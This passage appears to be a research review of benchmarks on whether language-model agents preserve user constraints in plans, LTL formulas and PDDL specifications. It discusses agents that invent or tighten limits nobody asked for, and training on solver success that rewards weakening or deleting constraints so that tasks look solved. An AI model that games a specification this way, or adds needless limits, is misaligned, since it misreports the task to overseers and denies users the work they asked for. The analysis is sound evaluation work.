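Users often mention a limit only when they see a plan that breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden world constraints about what is available (e.g. there is no iron at home) and hidden user constraints about preferences (e.g. the user worries about tools that generate high heat). In the main setting, a task has on average about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

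The agent proposes a plan, and language models judge whether it breaks any of the hidden constraints. A simulated user then reveals the broken ones, and the agent revises its plan. The task ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when it goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint. In the last case, the agent is usually repeating mistakes the user has already pointed out.

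Repeated violations of a constraint are the relevant measure of faithfulness. The first violation is weak evidence, because an agent can't preserve a constraint that nobody has told it about.

| Model | Tasks that ended with every constraint met | Same, and the plan was good enough | Repeated violations per task, world | Repeated violations per task, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
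| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 67.8% | 42.4% | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Average of ten models | 82.1% | 36.4% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The stronger models kept to most of the constraints they had learned. GPT-5's plans ran into four or five constraints per turn over about six turns, but it broke already known constraints only about 0.4 times per task. The stopping rule, which ended 17.9% of tasks on average, lowers these counts because it ends a task before an agent can break known constraints many times.

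Liu and colleagues tested whether the agents were losing track of earlier constraints by listing all the revealed constraints in the prompt at every turn. This raised the share of tasks that ended with every constraint met, typically by 5% to 15%. Some of the failures therefore came from losing track of constraints, even though the constraints had not been lost in a summary, as they were in the inbox incident. But for three of the four models, the share of plans that met every constraint and were also good enough rose by less than 3%. Most of the remaining failures were plans that obeyed the constraints but would not have done the job well.

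Agents were much worse at keeping constraints when the feedback concerned something else. In another experiment, the agent started with a plan that met the constraints but scored poorly on quality, and the team told it which qualities to improve. After up to six revisions, accuracy rose by around 10%, but the share of plans that met the constraints fell by roughly 40% for two open-weight models and 20% for two proprietary ones. DriftBench found a similar loss of constraints when users kept asking for improvements to a research plan.

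User constraints caused more failures than world constraints when the team tested each kind alone. This may be because a user constraint can rule out more options, and not because models give less weight to user constraints. For example, a worry about high heat rules out irons, steamers, hair dryers and perhaps a hot shower, while a missing iron removes only one tool.

### Long instructions and conditional rules

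A developer's instructions to an agent can be many pages long, and many of the rules apply only in certain circumstances. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects 707 instructions based on 50 real applications, including the programming tool Cursor. Each combines the application's standing instructions with a request that a language model drafted and a person rewrote. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words.

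A conditional constraint applies only in certain cases, such as a rule to include a certain keyword if the answer exceeds 100 words. The model first has to decide whether the condition holds. OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of the plainly stated constraints and 37.5% of the conditional ones.

Qi and colleagues tested whether models break conditional rules because they misjudge the condition or because they fail to follow the rule itself. They took conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the condition and asked again. For more than 30% of the errors, the model now obeyed, and the researchers concluded that it had misjudged the condition. In the other cases, the model still broke the rule.

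These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from early 2025 or before. The best model followed every constraint in only 27.2% of instructions, and all of them almost never did so when an instruction exceeded 6,000 words. The scores also show that assuming constraints are independent can be very misleading. o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of all constraints. With 12 independent constraints per instruction, that rate would give a perfect response 0.2% of the time, but o1-mini gave one 26.9% of the time. Some instructions have far fewer than 12 applicable constraints, and failures probably cluster in difficult instructions.

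Newer studies still find a gap between success on single constraints and success on whole tasks. In *OctoBench* (2026), programming agents pass most individual checks but often fail the task as a whole. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations of four to ten user turns. The models kept track of constraints as the conversation grew, but each added constraint lowered the share of tasks they completed. Some decline is unavoidable even if a model handles every constraint equally well, because each added constraint is another chance to fail. However, *Instruction Capacity* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier work that models also follow instructions less well when there are more of them, which would lower the success rate on each constraint too.

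### Errors the scores miss

All these tests can detect when an agent weakens, drops or shifts a constraint, but only if its answer breaks the user's limit. Only some of them can detect a limit that the agent has tightened or invented.

| Score | When a tightened or invented limit lowers it |
|---|---|
| DeepPlanning, travel | When the limit excludes an option the user required, such as the best-rated restaurant |
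| DeepPlanning, shopping | When the limit excludes a product in the correct cart |
| HiMAP-Travel, budget | Never, if the agent still produces a trip |
| AdaPlanBench | When the limit makes the plan too poor to pass on quality |
| AGENTIF | Only if the limit makes the response break another rule |

A budget check can miss an agent that applies a lower limit than the user set. Suppose a user allows 4,000 yuan for a trip and the agent treats the limit as 3,000. One sample itinerary in *DeepPlanning*, two days in Nanjing for three people, costs 2,923 yuan, so it would pass under either limit. The user may get a cheaper hotel than they were willing to pay for, but the agent's score does not fall. If the user instead asks for the highest-rated restaurant nearby, an agent that adds its own price limit may exclude that restaurant, and the check will catch the error because few other answers are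 acceptable.

The shopping tasks are the most sensitive to an agent being too strict because only one cart is correct. If the user wants a product rated above 4.7 and the agent insists on 4.8, it will reject a correct product rated 4.75. But an agent can still tighten the budget without affecting its score. The instructions tell it to recommend the cheapest suitable cart even if it exceeds the budget, so an agent that reads 1,000 yuan as 900 should submit the same 950-yuan cart. It would wrongly tell the user that the budget is too small, but that message isn't scored. When the cart is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the agent was too strict, too lax or bad at combining coupons.

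In AdaPlanBench, an agent that is told of a concern about high heat and avoids all warmth has made the constraint stricter than the user stated. Its plan may then fail on effectiveness because it removes the wrinkles badly, but the benchmark would score this as a poor plan rather than a misread preference. The benchmark also treats every stated worry as a hard constraint, so an agent that took "I am concerned about" as a soft preference would lose marks, even though many users might read the phrase the same way.

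Overly strict behavior is especially hard to detect when a rule is conditional. Suppose a user says, "If the hotel costs more than 200 dollars a night, ask me first." An agent that asks about every hotel is tiresome but never breaks this rule. AGENTIF leaves out conditional rules whose condition doesn't hold, but including them would not expose the problem, because asking about a cheap hotel also satisfies the rule.

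Classifying errors by hand or with a language model could fill this gap, but only if there is a category for needless limits. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts planning errors into six types, including constraint violations, illogical steps and misunderstood goals, but none is specifically for needless limits. When models had to write a complete plan at once, the judge found constraint violations in 16.4% of GPT-5's plans, 16.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 24.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

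The same benchmark includes tasks with contradictory constraints, which the agent should refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of them. An agent that drops one of the conflicting constraints may miss the contradiction, so these tasks can reveal dropped constraints that would go unnoticed in an ordinary plan. They can't reveal excessive strictness, because an agent that tightens every limit will still find all the real contradictions. It will also find false ones, but those would count against it only if it refused tasks that have a solution.

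## Translating temporal words into logical formulas

A logical formula has to state the limit explicitly, so it shows whether the agent took the budget to be 4,000 yuan or 3,000, which a finished itinerary doesn't. When a language model translates an English rule into linear temporal logic (LTL), researchers can therefore compare its reading with the intended one and tell when it is too strict as easily as when it is too loose.

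The one weakness in the evidence is that a model can understand a rule and still express it badly in a formal language, as the formalisers did when they lost most of the orderings in PDDL2.1.

### Names, structure and equivalence

To translate an instruction into a logical formula, a model must match phrases to propositions, which are named facts that are true or false at each step, and build the temporal structure that connects them. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that tests these two tasks separately.

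In one example, a warehouse robot must at every moment be delivering a long chair to the loading dock, waiting, or looking for a glass for alcoholic drinks. "Lifting" replaces each of these three phrases with a placeholder. The model can then translate the simpler sentence as G(prop_1 ∨ prop_2 ∨ prop_3). "Grounding" links each placeholder to a name that the robot's software recognises, so the long chair becomes "bench" and the glass becomes "wine_glass".

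Differently written formulas can have the same meaning, so a fair test compares the traces they allow. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, do this with a program called Spot. Let I be the intended formula and P the one the model produced. Spot runs two searches:

1. It looks for a trace that satisfies P but not I.
2. It looks for a trace that satisfies I but not P.

If both searches fail, the formulas are equivalent. If only the first finds a trace, the model has weakened the constraint. If only the second does, the model has strengthened it. If both do, the model has shifted it. The searches can't distinguish an invented constraint from a strengthened one.

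The translation studies use infinite traces. In the examples below, the last state therefore continues forever.

### "Unless" read as "if not"

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. One concerns a navigation system that can use two inertial modules at once. While it uses both, it must use a weighted average of their angles, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns.

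Let d mean that the system is using both modules, w that it is using the weighted average, and x that either it switches to one module or GPS returns.

- The reference formula is G(d → (w U x)).
- GPT-4o produced G((d ∧ ¬x) → w).

GPT-4o translated "unless" as "if not". Its formula applies to each step separately and requires the average only while both modules are in use. The reference formula requires the system to keep using the average until an exit event happens. The last column of the table replaces the reference's "until" with "weak until".

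| What happens | GPT-4o's formula | Reference | Reference with weak until |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system uses both modules and the average, then GPS returns | allows | allows | allows |
| The system uses both modules and the average, stops using either, and GPS returns later | allows | forbids | forbids |
| The system uses both modules and the average forever, with no exit event | allows | forbids | allows |

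Every trace that satisfies the reference also satisfies GPT-4o's formula, so GPT-4o weakened the constraint as the reference defines it. But the reference may be too strict, because it requires an exit event to happen eventually, and the English sentence doesn't imply that GPS will ever return. With weak until, the only disagreement in the table is whether the system must continue averaging after it stops using both modules. GPT-4o's reading is reasonable if it need not, and an engineer might well take that view.

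People also struggle with "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) asked people to translate LTL formulas into English, and in each of three rounds, 15% to 24% of the answers were wrong. In one round, 9 of the 11 participants confused "until" with "weak until". Participants also often assumed an "always" that the formula didn't contain. A reference formula written by a person is therefore good evidence of what a sentence means, but it can be wrong.

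### Permission rules that lose one half

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from software documents. Each model translated every requirement five times, producing 450 formulas in total. The models did worst on two short rules about permission, succeeding 17% and 27% of the time. They were right every time on a rule that tells a system to retry a failed setup until one of several things happens, which Newcomb and Ochoa had rated as hard.

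LTL has no operator for permission, so a translator has to turn "may" into a proposition such as "the system permits an override". The rule with the 17% success rate allows manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. Let a mean that automatic mode selection is active, m that EMCON holds, h that HERO holds, and p that the system permits an override. GPT-5 mini produced:

G((a ∧ ¬m ∧ ¬h) → X p)

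This formula permits an override when neither EMCON nor HERO holds, but it doesn't forbid one when either does. Its "if" part is false throughout EMCON, so the formula imposes no restriction at those steps. One formula that covers both cases is G(a → (p ↔ (¬m ∧ ¬h))), where ↔ means "exactly when".

Two traces show how the formulas differ. In the first, automatic selection is active, EMCON holds and the system permits an override. The rule forbids this, but GPT-5 mini's formula allows it. In the second, the system permits an override, EMCON then begins, and the system withdraws permission. The rule allows this, but GPT-5 mini's formula forbids it because the X (next) operator requires permission at the next step. GPT-5 mini's formula is therefore not just a weaker version of the rule, as it would be without the X.

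The rule with the 27% success rate concerns calls. Only the user who started a call may talk, and the others can only listen. For any one user, let i mean that this user started the call, t that the user can talk, and l that the user can listen. The full rule is then:

G((i → t) ∧ (¬i → (¬t ∧ l)))

Newcomb and Ochoa report that many of the models' formulas covered the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse. They describe this error in words, but a formula that leaves out the listeners would be G(i → t). If Alice starts a call and both she and Bob can talk, G(i → t) allows this but the full rule forbids it. The formula is weaker than the rule because removing one of two conditions joined by "and" can only allow more.

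Reversing the arrow gives G(t → i), which means that only the caller can talk. This keeps Bob quiet, but it also allows a call in which Bob can't hear Alice. The direction would matter just as much to an office agent, which could accept anyone's approval if it read "only Dana may approve payments" as "Dana may approve payments".

More attempts did not reliably fix these errors. Four of the six models never translated the override rule correctly in five attempts, and three never translated the speaking rule correctly. If the errors had been random slips, at least one attempt would usually have succeeded.

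### Other words that change a constraint

A small change to a formula can make it stricter or looser than the instruction. The table compares examples from Ma and colleagues, Quansah and Bonnah, and *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), which tests small models that can run on local computers. Some formulas are simplified.

| Source | What the sentence says | Intended | Produced | Error, with a trace that shows it |
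|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | In valid mode, the system "will" set an output | G(v → F o) | G(v → o) | Strengthened: forbids setting the output one step after the mode begins |
| Ma and colleagues | Start adjusting the heading "as soon as possible" after a command | G(c → X h) | G(c → F h) | Weakened: allows the adjustment to start ten steps later |
| Quansah and Bonnah | An example in letters only | p U (q → r) | (p U q) → r | Strengthened: forbids p followed by q if r never holds |
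| Andresel and colleagues | No message is left undelivered | G(m → F d) | G d | Strengthened: forbids a trace with no messages and no deliveries |
| Andresel and colleagues | No request shall be granted | G ¬g | G ¬r | Shifted: forbids a request that the system refuses, and allows a grant without a request |
| Andresel and colleagues | The system eventually reaches a safe state | G F s | F s | Weakened: allows the system to reach safety once and then leave it for good |

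Several of these errors are debatable. "As soon as possible" doesn't necessarily mean the very next step, and many readers would accept F s for "eventually reaches a safe state". Andresel and colleagues list that sentence as ambiguous.

The message example is a clearer mistake, and it depended on the wording. The same system translated "Every message is eventually delivered" correctly but produced G d for "No message is left undelivered". An agent using G d would require a delivery at every step, even if no one had sent a message.

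None of these errors is clearly an invented constraint. The closest cases are seven formulas in which Newcomb and Ochoa found an implication that the requirement didn't state. Some may be invented constraints, while others may be overly strict readings of words in the requirement.

### Wrong names

Quansah and Bonnah report some of the lowest scores for general-purpose models. Their collection has 218,871 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and home automation. Each comes with definitions of the propositions the formula should use. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced an equivalent formula 7.1% of the time, GPT-4o 8.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.2%. With five examples, the scores rose to between 12.9% and 15.4%.

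The main cause was wrong names. The models often used names that didn't match the definitions, or made up propositions that the definitions didn't include. Suppose p means that a car has detected a lane departure, q that it has detected an obstacle, and s that its sensor calibrates. "The sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle" is then G(q → F s). A wrong name can damage this formula in several ways:

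- G(p → F s) makes a lane departure trigger the calibration. This shifts the constraint, because the car may ignore obstacles and must calibrate after lane departures.
- If the model makes up a new name for the obstacle and the car's software treats unknown names as false, nothing ever triggers the rule. The car has in effect dropped it.
- If the model makes up a new name for the calibration, the car can never satisfy the rule once it detects an obstacle.

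An equivalence check rejects all these formulas because of their wrong names, even though the model understood "after" and "eventually". The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models misread temporal words. Without examples, about a third of GPT-4o's outputs also weren't valid formulas, and the paper doesn't report how many of the remaining failures came from wrong names.

Structure caused more of the errors in Quansah and Bonnah's own system, which scored 27.8% after training on these requirements. They examined 100 of its wrong formulas that had passed basic logical checks. In 41%, the system applied an operator to the wrong part of the formula, and in 28% it confused similar operators, such as until and weak until. Wrong, missing or made-up propositions accounted for 17%, and other grounding failures for 9%.

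VLTL-Bench shows the effect of grounding more directly. NL2TL, which uses a small model trained for translation, scored 100% in all three scenarios when it received sentences with placeholders. When the system also had to find the phrases and ground them, the scores fell to between 46.2% and 60.1%. Grounding was hardest in the warehouse, which has 80 types of object. The best method there found every name in only 13.0% of sentences.

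The full warehouse score of 46.2% seems oddly high if the system rarely found all the names. The test was probably easier than an equivalence check. The full test's scores almost exactly match the share of formulas that accepted one good sample trace and rejected one bad one, and a formula with a wrong name can pass such a test by luck.

In the spacecraft requirements, GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the propositions but got only 49 of the 112 formulas right. Ma and colleagues found that misread timing and lost nesting caused most of the errors. For example, GPT-4o lost the nesting expressed by "unless" when it merged the exception with the condition that triggers the rule.

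### Which formulas models get wrong

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) examined which features of a formula predict failure. They used Spot to generate random formulas and kept 897 that all differed in meaning. A program turned each formula into literal English, and three language models paraphrased the result. All propositions were placeholders, so grounding could not affect the scores. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8%.

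The team then used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of success when the other features stay the same. The last column of the table shows how the odds change when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds of a correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the automaton | −0.815 | multiplied by 0.44 |
| Size of the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark | −0.438 | multiplied by 0.65 |
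| Temporal depth | −0.257 | multiplied by 0.77 |
| Length of the English sentence | −0.090 | multiplied by 0.91 |
| Size of the formula as written | −0.088 | multiplied by 0.92 |

The automaton is a machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts the trace if it satisfies the formula. Its size reflects how much it has to track. Temporal depth is the number of temporal operators nested inside one another, which is two in G(a → F b). For a model that succeeds 67% of the time, increasing the automaton's size by one standard deviation would lower the success rate to about 47%.

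Once the regression accounted for the other features, sentence length was a statistically significant predictor for only one of the five models, while temporal depth was significant for all five. A long instruction with a simple structure may therefore be easier to translate than a short one with several nested conditions.

However, complexity can't explain the failures on permission rules. The rule about who may talk has a temporal depth of one, and its automaton needs only one state, yet models got it right just 27% of the time. Bayat and colleagues started with formulas and wrote sentences to match them, so their sentences follow the logic closely. But people who write requirements use "only" and "except" without thinking about the direction of the implication.

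Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases in this benchmark that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of the full set. The rewrites raised the average success rate by about 9 percentage points without examples and 11 with them, so many apparent translation errors were problems with the English.

### Why scores range from near zero to 100%

The tests differ so much that their scores can't be compared as a simple ranking of models.

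| Test | Who or what translated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| VLTL-Bench, with placeholders | NL2TL | 100% |
| VLTL-Bench, with grounding | NL2TL plus other models | 46.2% to 60.1% |
| Software requirements | Six general-purpose models | 63% to 83% |
| Spacecraft requirements | GPT-4o without examples | 43.8% |
| Spacecraft requirements | Req2LTL with GPT-4o | 88.4% |
| Random formulas, with placeholders | Five general-purpose models without examples | 44.5% to 67.7% |
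| Instructions for a robot on a map of coloured regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |
| Requirements from 13 fields, with defined names | Three general-purpose models | 7.1% to 15.4% |

Grounding explains part of the range in scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.7% on random formulas and 48.4% when it had to connect instructions to a robot's map, though the sentences also differed. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on the spacecraft requirements and 8.3% on the requirements with defined names. Experts judged the spacecraft formulas, so they could have accepted a different name for the right fact.

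Accuracy also depends on how the requirements are worded and structured. With GPT-4o, NL2TL's prompting method scored at least 96.0% on each of three academic collections but 65.2% on the spacecraft requirements. The spacecraft requirements average 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 for the academic sentences, and 63.2% of them have two or more layers of nesting, compared with 9.8%. Even the spacecraft set excludes rules with explicit deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, though users often give agents such rules.

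Ma and colleagues' method, Req2LTL, makes translation easier by splitting it between a language model and an ordinary program. The model breaks the sentence into a tree of conditions, relations and facts, and the program turns the tree into LTL. Without the tree, the score with GPT-4o fell from 88.4% to 65.2%.

Newer models also do better on the same test. On VLTL-Bench's sentences with placeholders, a prompting method called nl2spec scored 46.3–51.1% with GPT-3.5-turbo and 88.4–91.6% with GPT-4.1-mini. The three models that Quansah and Bonnah compared date from 2024. The strongest models in any of these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger ones, so current models may do better.

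Finally, results vary with how researchers treat ambiguity. Andresel and colleagues tested a small model on 36 difficult sentences and scored the results twice. The model got 50.0% right when only one expert's reading counted and 63.9% when other plausible readings also counted, so five of its 18 apparent errors were defensible.

One of the sentences reads, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." It could apply when at least one of a and b is false, or only when both are. Without a similar example in the prompt, the model used the second reading, while the expert had used the first. When the prompt included a nearly identical sentence with the expert's formula, the model followed that formula. Training can also teach a model which reading a benchmark counts as correct. This may help explain how a trained translator can score 100% on VLTL-Bench, which takes 36 of its 43 templates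 from the same earlier benchmark.

### Are the errors too strict or too loose?

None of these studies counts how many wrong formulas are strengthened, weakened or shifted, although the type of error affects safety. *Safe Autoformalization* points out that a formula used to enforce a rule is safe only if everything it allows satisfies the intended rule. A strengthened formula meets this condition, but a weakened one allows violations.

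Newcomb and Ochoa come closest to counting weakened or shifted formulas. About 113 of their 450 formulas were wrong, and 23 of these were weakened or shifted because they could be true when the system had broken the rule. Another category contains 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement, but an omission can make a rule either weaker or stricter. Dropping the listeners from the speaking rule weakens it, while dropping "unless the client approves" from "do not send the contract unless the client approves" bans sending altogether.

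VLTL-Bench gives indirect evidence, because it tests each formula on one trace the formula should accept and one it should reject. These are the results for NL2TL with its better grounding method.

| Scenario | Right on both traces | Rejected the good trace | Accepted the bad trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 54.4% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| Traffic lights | 60.8% | 19.8% | 19.4% |
| Warehouse | 46.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |

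The two kinds of error were about equally common, and no formula was wrong on both traces. But this balance may be due more to wrong names than to misread temporal words. If none of a formula's names appear in either trace, it will usually accept both or reject both, which is correct for only one of them. Two traces are also too few to determine whether a formula is strengthened, weakened or shifted overall.

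A full count would take little extra work for studies that already use Spot, since its two searches show the direction of each error. *Path2Spec* (2026) does something similar for computer program specifications, using a solver to test whether each generated specification is weaker than a reference. It separately tests the inputs a program must handle and the outputs it may produce, and puts specifications in their own category when the two comparisons point in opposite directions.

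## Formal specifications that can be solved but do not match the request

When a language model translates a request into a formal specification, the solver receives only the specification. Any plan it finds meets every constraint in the specification, but the model may have written the wrong constraints. Running a plan validator on the same specification does not catch this, because the validator has no access to the request either.

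The tests of CoPE's formalisers avoided this problem by checking plans against human-written PDDL. An agent working for a user normally has no such reference.

### How deleting one condition makes a task easy

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract but to get the client's approval first. The client will approve it only after the agent has corrected the price. The main parts of a faithful PDDL specification could look like this:

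```
(:action correct-price
  :effect (price-correct))

(:action ask-client
  :precondition (and (price-correct) (client-reachable))
  :effect (approved))

(:action send-contract
  :precondition (approved)
  :effect (sent))

(:init (client-reachable))
(:goal (sent))
```

The shortest plan has three actions: correct the price, ask the client and send the contract. Actions in this kind of planning have only one possible outcome, so asking always produces approval. If the model leaves out the line `:precondition (approved)`, the shortest plan is just to send the contract, without the client's approval and with the wrong price.

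PDDL treats any fact missing from the starting state as false. If the client is on holiday, the model should therefore leave out `(client-reachable)`, and the faithful specification has no plan. The table compares this specification with two wrong versions, the last of which assumes a fourth action for asking a lawyer.

| What the agent needs before sending | Client reachable | Client away |
|---|---|---|
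| The client's approval (what the user said) | 3 actions | No plan |
| Nothing (dropped constraint) | 1 action | 1 action |
| The client's and a lawyer's approval (invented constraint) | 4 actions | No plan |

When the client is away, only the specification that does not match the request can be solved. The agent should tell the user that it can't send the contract yet, but a system that counts solved tasks would record that response as a failure.

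The mistake can also be in the starting state or the goal. A model could keep the rule for sending but add `(approved)` to the starting state, which again lets the agent send the contract at once. Or it could weaken the goal, for example by requiring only a correct price.

### Planetarium's test for equivalent problems

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solvable PDDL describes the right problem. Its benchmark has 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL files about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The model receives the rules for the actions and writes only the objects, the starting state and the goal. The benchmark therefore tests whether the translation preserves the task, but not whether it preserves separate user constraints.

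Like LTL formulas, two PDDL files can be written differently and still mean the same thing. Planetarium's equivalence test works as follows:

1. It turns the starting state and the goal of each file into graphs, with a point for every object and every fact, and lines that show which objects each fact concerns.
2. It completes each goal by adding every fact that must be true whenever the agent reaches the goal.
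3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the two files' graphs identical.

Suppose a robot with two grippers has to bring two balls to room 1. One file's goal lists only the balls' positions, and another's also requires both grippers to be free. These goals are equivalent because a ball lying in a room isn't in a gripper. A third file's goal lists only the first ball's position. A solver would find a plan for all three files, but the test rejects the third because the second ball could be anywhere, so Step 2 cannot add its position.

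Some descriptions, such as a request for any tower of three blocks, don't say which objects to use. For these, the test compares the starting states and the goals separately, so any suitable choice of blocks passes.

Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% could be read by a program and 94.4% had a plan, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The best model, a Gemma 2 27B the team had trained on the benchmark, reached 34.2%.

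Part of this gap has causes other than misread requests. The models often gave objects types, such as "block", although the rules for the blocks and balls did not use types. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error. Some descriptions also require reasoning in addition to translation. If the user asks for every stack to be turned upside down, the model has to work out where each block should end up.

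*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites the 24.8% and 34.2% figures as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck in making agents safe. The figures come from one benchmark and from models released in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models translate.

### Newer scores

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on samples from Planetarium and other collections. The system accepts a PDDL file only if a program can read it, it fits the rules for the actions, a planner solves it, a validator confirms the plan, and a language model judges that the file matches the description. If a file fails, the model can try to repair it up to twice.

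| Problems | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, no example in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Planetarium, one example | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| The same kinds of task from AutoPlanBench, one example | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Tasks with durations or quantities, one example | 73.3% | 6.7% |

AutoPlanBench's descriptions are easier to translate because a program wrote them from the reference files, using a fixed phrase for each fact. The 6.7% in the last row probably exaggerates the problem. Planetarium's equivalence test does not cover those tasks, so Rosa and colleagues required each file to have the same facts and the same quantity to optimise as the reference. A file that describes the task properly could still fail this comparison. They report a similar pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, where acceptance is often high but the rate of matches to the reference varies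 more.

Repairing a file can also make it less accurate. On delivery and satellite tasks without an example, repair raised acceptance from 40.0% to 41.7%, while matches to the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. The model that judged the files may have caused some of this decline. The researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had rejected 8 of 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of 7 unfaithful ones.

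### Why rewarding success favours weaker constraints

The risk grows if developers use the solver's verdict to train the model. A weaker specification has a plan whenever the faithful one does, while a stricter one may have none. For a solver with unlimited time, a reward of 1 for finding a plan and 0 for finding none therefore gives:

reward for a stricter specification ≤ reward for the faithful one ≤ reward for a weaker one

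The three specifications often get the same reward. In the contract example, all three have a plan when the client is reachable, so the model has no incentive to drop the approval or to stop requiring the lawyer's approval. A weaker specification gets a higher reward than the faithful one only when the faithful one fails, and a stricter specification gets a lower reward only when its extra condition makes the solver fail. In practice, solvers also have time limits. Removing a constraint often makes a plan quicker to find, but not always, because constraints can narrow the search.

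The pressure to change a request is greatest when no correct specification of it can be solved. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) collects 90 goals, many from people with no experience of PDDL, and 45 of the goals cannot be expressed in PDDL. Any solvable PDDL written for one of those 45 must have changed the goal, so rewarding solvable PDDL would reward only wrong translations of them.

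### Training a model on the solver's verdict

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write PDDL without showing it any correct examples. The model wrote the action rules as well as the starting state and goal, so it could change any part of the task. A planner then had 60 seconds to find a plan.

The same model played three roles, each with its own reward or training target:

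- The Actor writes the first specification. It receives 1 if the planner solves it, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score.
- The Judge gives the specification a score between 0 and 1, which is its prediction of whether the planner will succeed.
- The Editor repairs a failed specification up to five times, using the planner's error messages. It receives 1 if the planner eventually succeeds, minus 0.1 for each repair.

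None of these rewards depends on whether the specification matches the request. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained only on the planner's verdict could learn to weaken goals, remove constraints or change the meaning of facts. The Editor's reward could strengthen this incentive. The Editor receives 0.7 if it takes three repairs to fix a constraint properly, but 0.9 if it makes the task solvable in one repair by deleting the constraint.

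To measure faithfulness, the team compared each solved specification with a reference that played no part in training. A specification counts as a faithful success if the planner solves it and it passes three tests:

1. Its goal is equivalent to the reference goal, apart from differences in names.
2. It has the same objects, with the same types.
3. Its actions have matching preconditions and effects, and its plan works under the reference rules.

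Semantic drift is the share of solved specifications that fail this check. The full system solved 70.8% of tasks and was faithful on 66.3%, so its drift was (70.8 − 66.3) / 70.8 = 6.4%. The table compares the full system with other setups on the same four kinds of task. LLM+P is an earlier method that asks a model to write PDDL without special training.

| Setup | Solved | Solved faithfully | Drift |
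|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| LLM+P with Qwen, up to six attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen with repairs but no training | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o with repairs but no training | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Training on the planner's verdict alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full system without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full system | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

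The model trained on the planner's verdict alone solved more tasks than either version of LLM+P, but it solved fewer of them faithfully. Counting only solved tasks would therefore have made this training look like an improvement.

The paper also reports each type of drift as a share of all drift. Multiplying that share by a setup's overall drift rate gives the percentage of the setup's solved specifications with that fault.

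| Setup | Weakened goal | Omitted constraint | Changed object types | Changed action rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 6.4% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Training on the planner's verdict alone | 13.7% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Full system without the Judge | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Full system | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

Weakened goals were more than twice as common after training on the verdict alone as with LLM+P, and omitted constraints also increased. The argument about rewards predicts both increases. However, there is no category for constraints that are too strict, and some of the changed action rules may be stricter than the reference, so the figures don't show how much more common weakening was than strengthening.

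It is also unclear why the Judge helps so much. It is trained to predict the planner's verdict, so a perfect Judge would give every solvable specification a score of 1, faithful or not. But its average score was 0.76 for faithful specifications and 0.48 for solvable but unfaithful ones, so the benefit seems to depend on the Judge's errors in predicting the verdict. Unfaithful specifications may resemble broken ones, which the Judge has learned to score low, in which case a more accurate Judge might be less useful.

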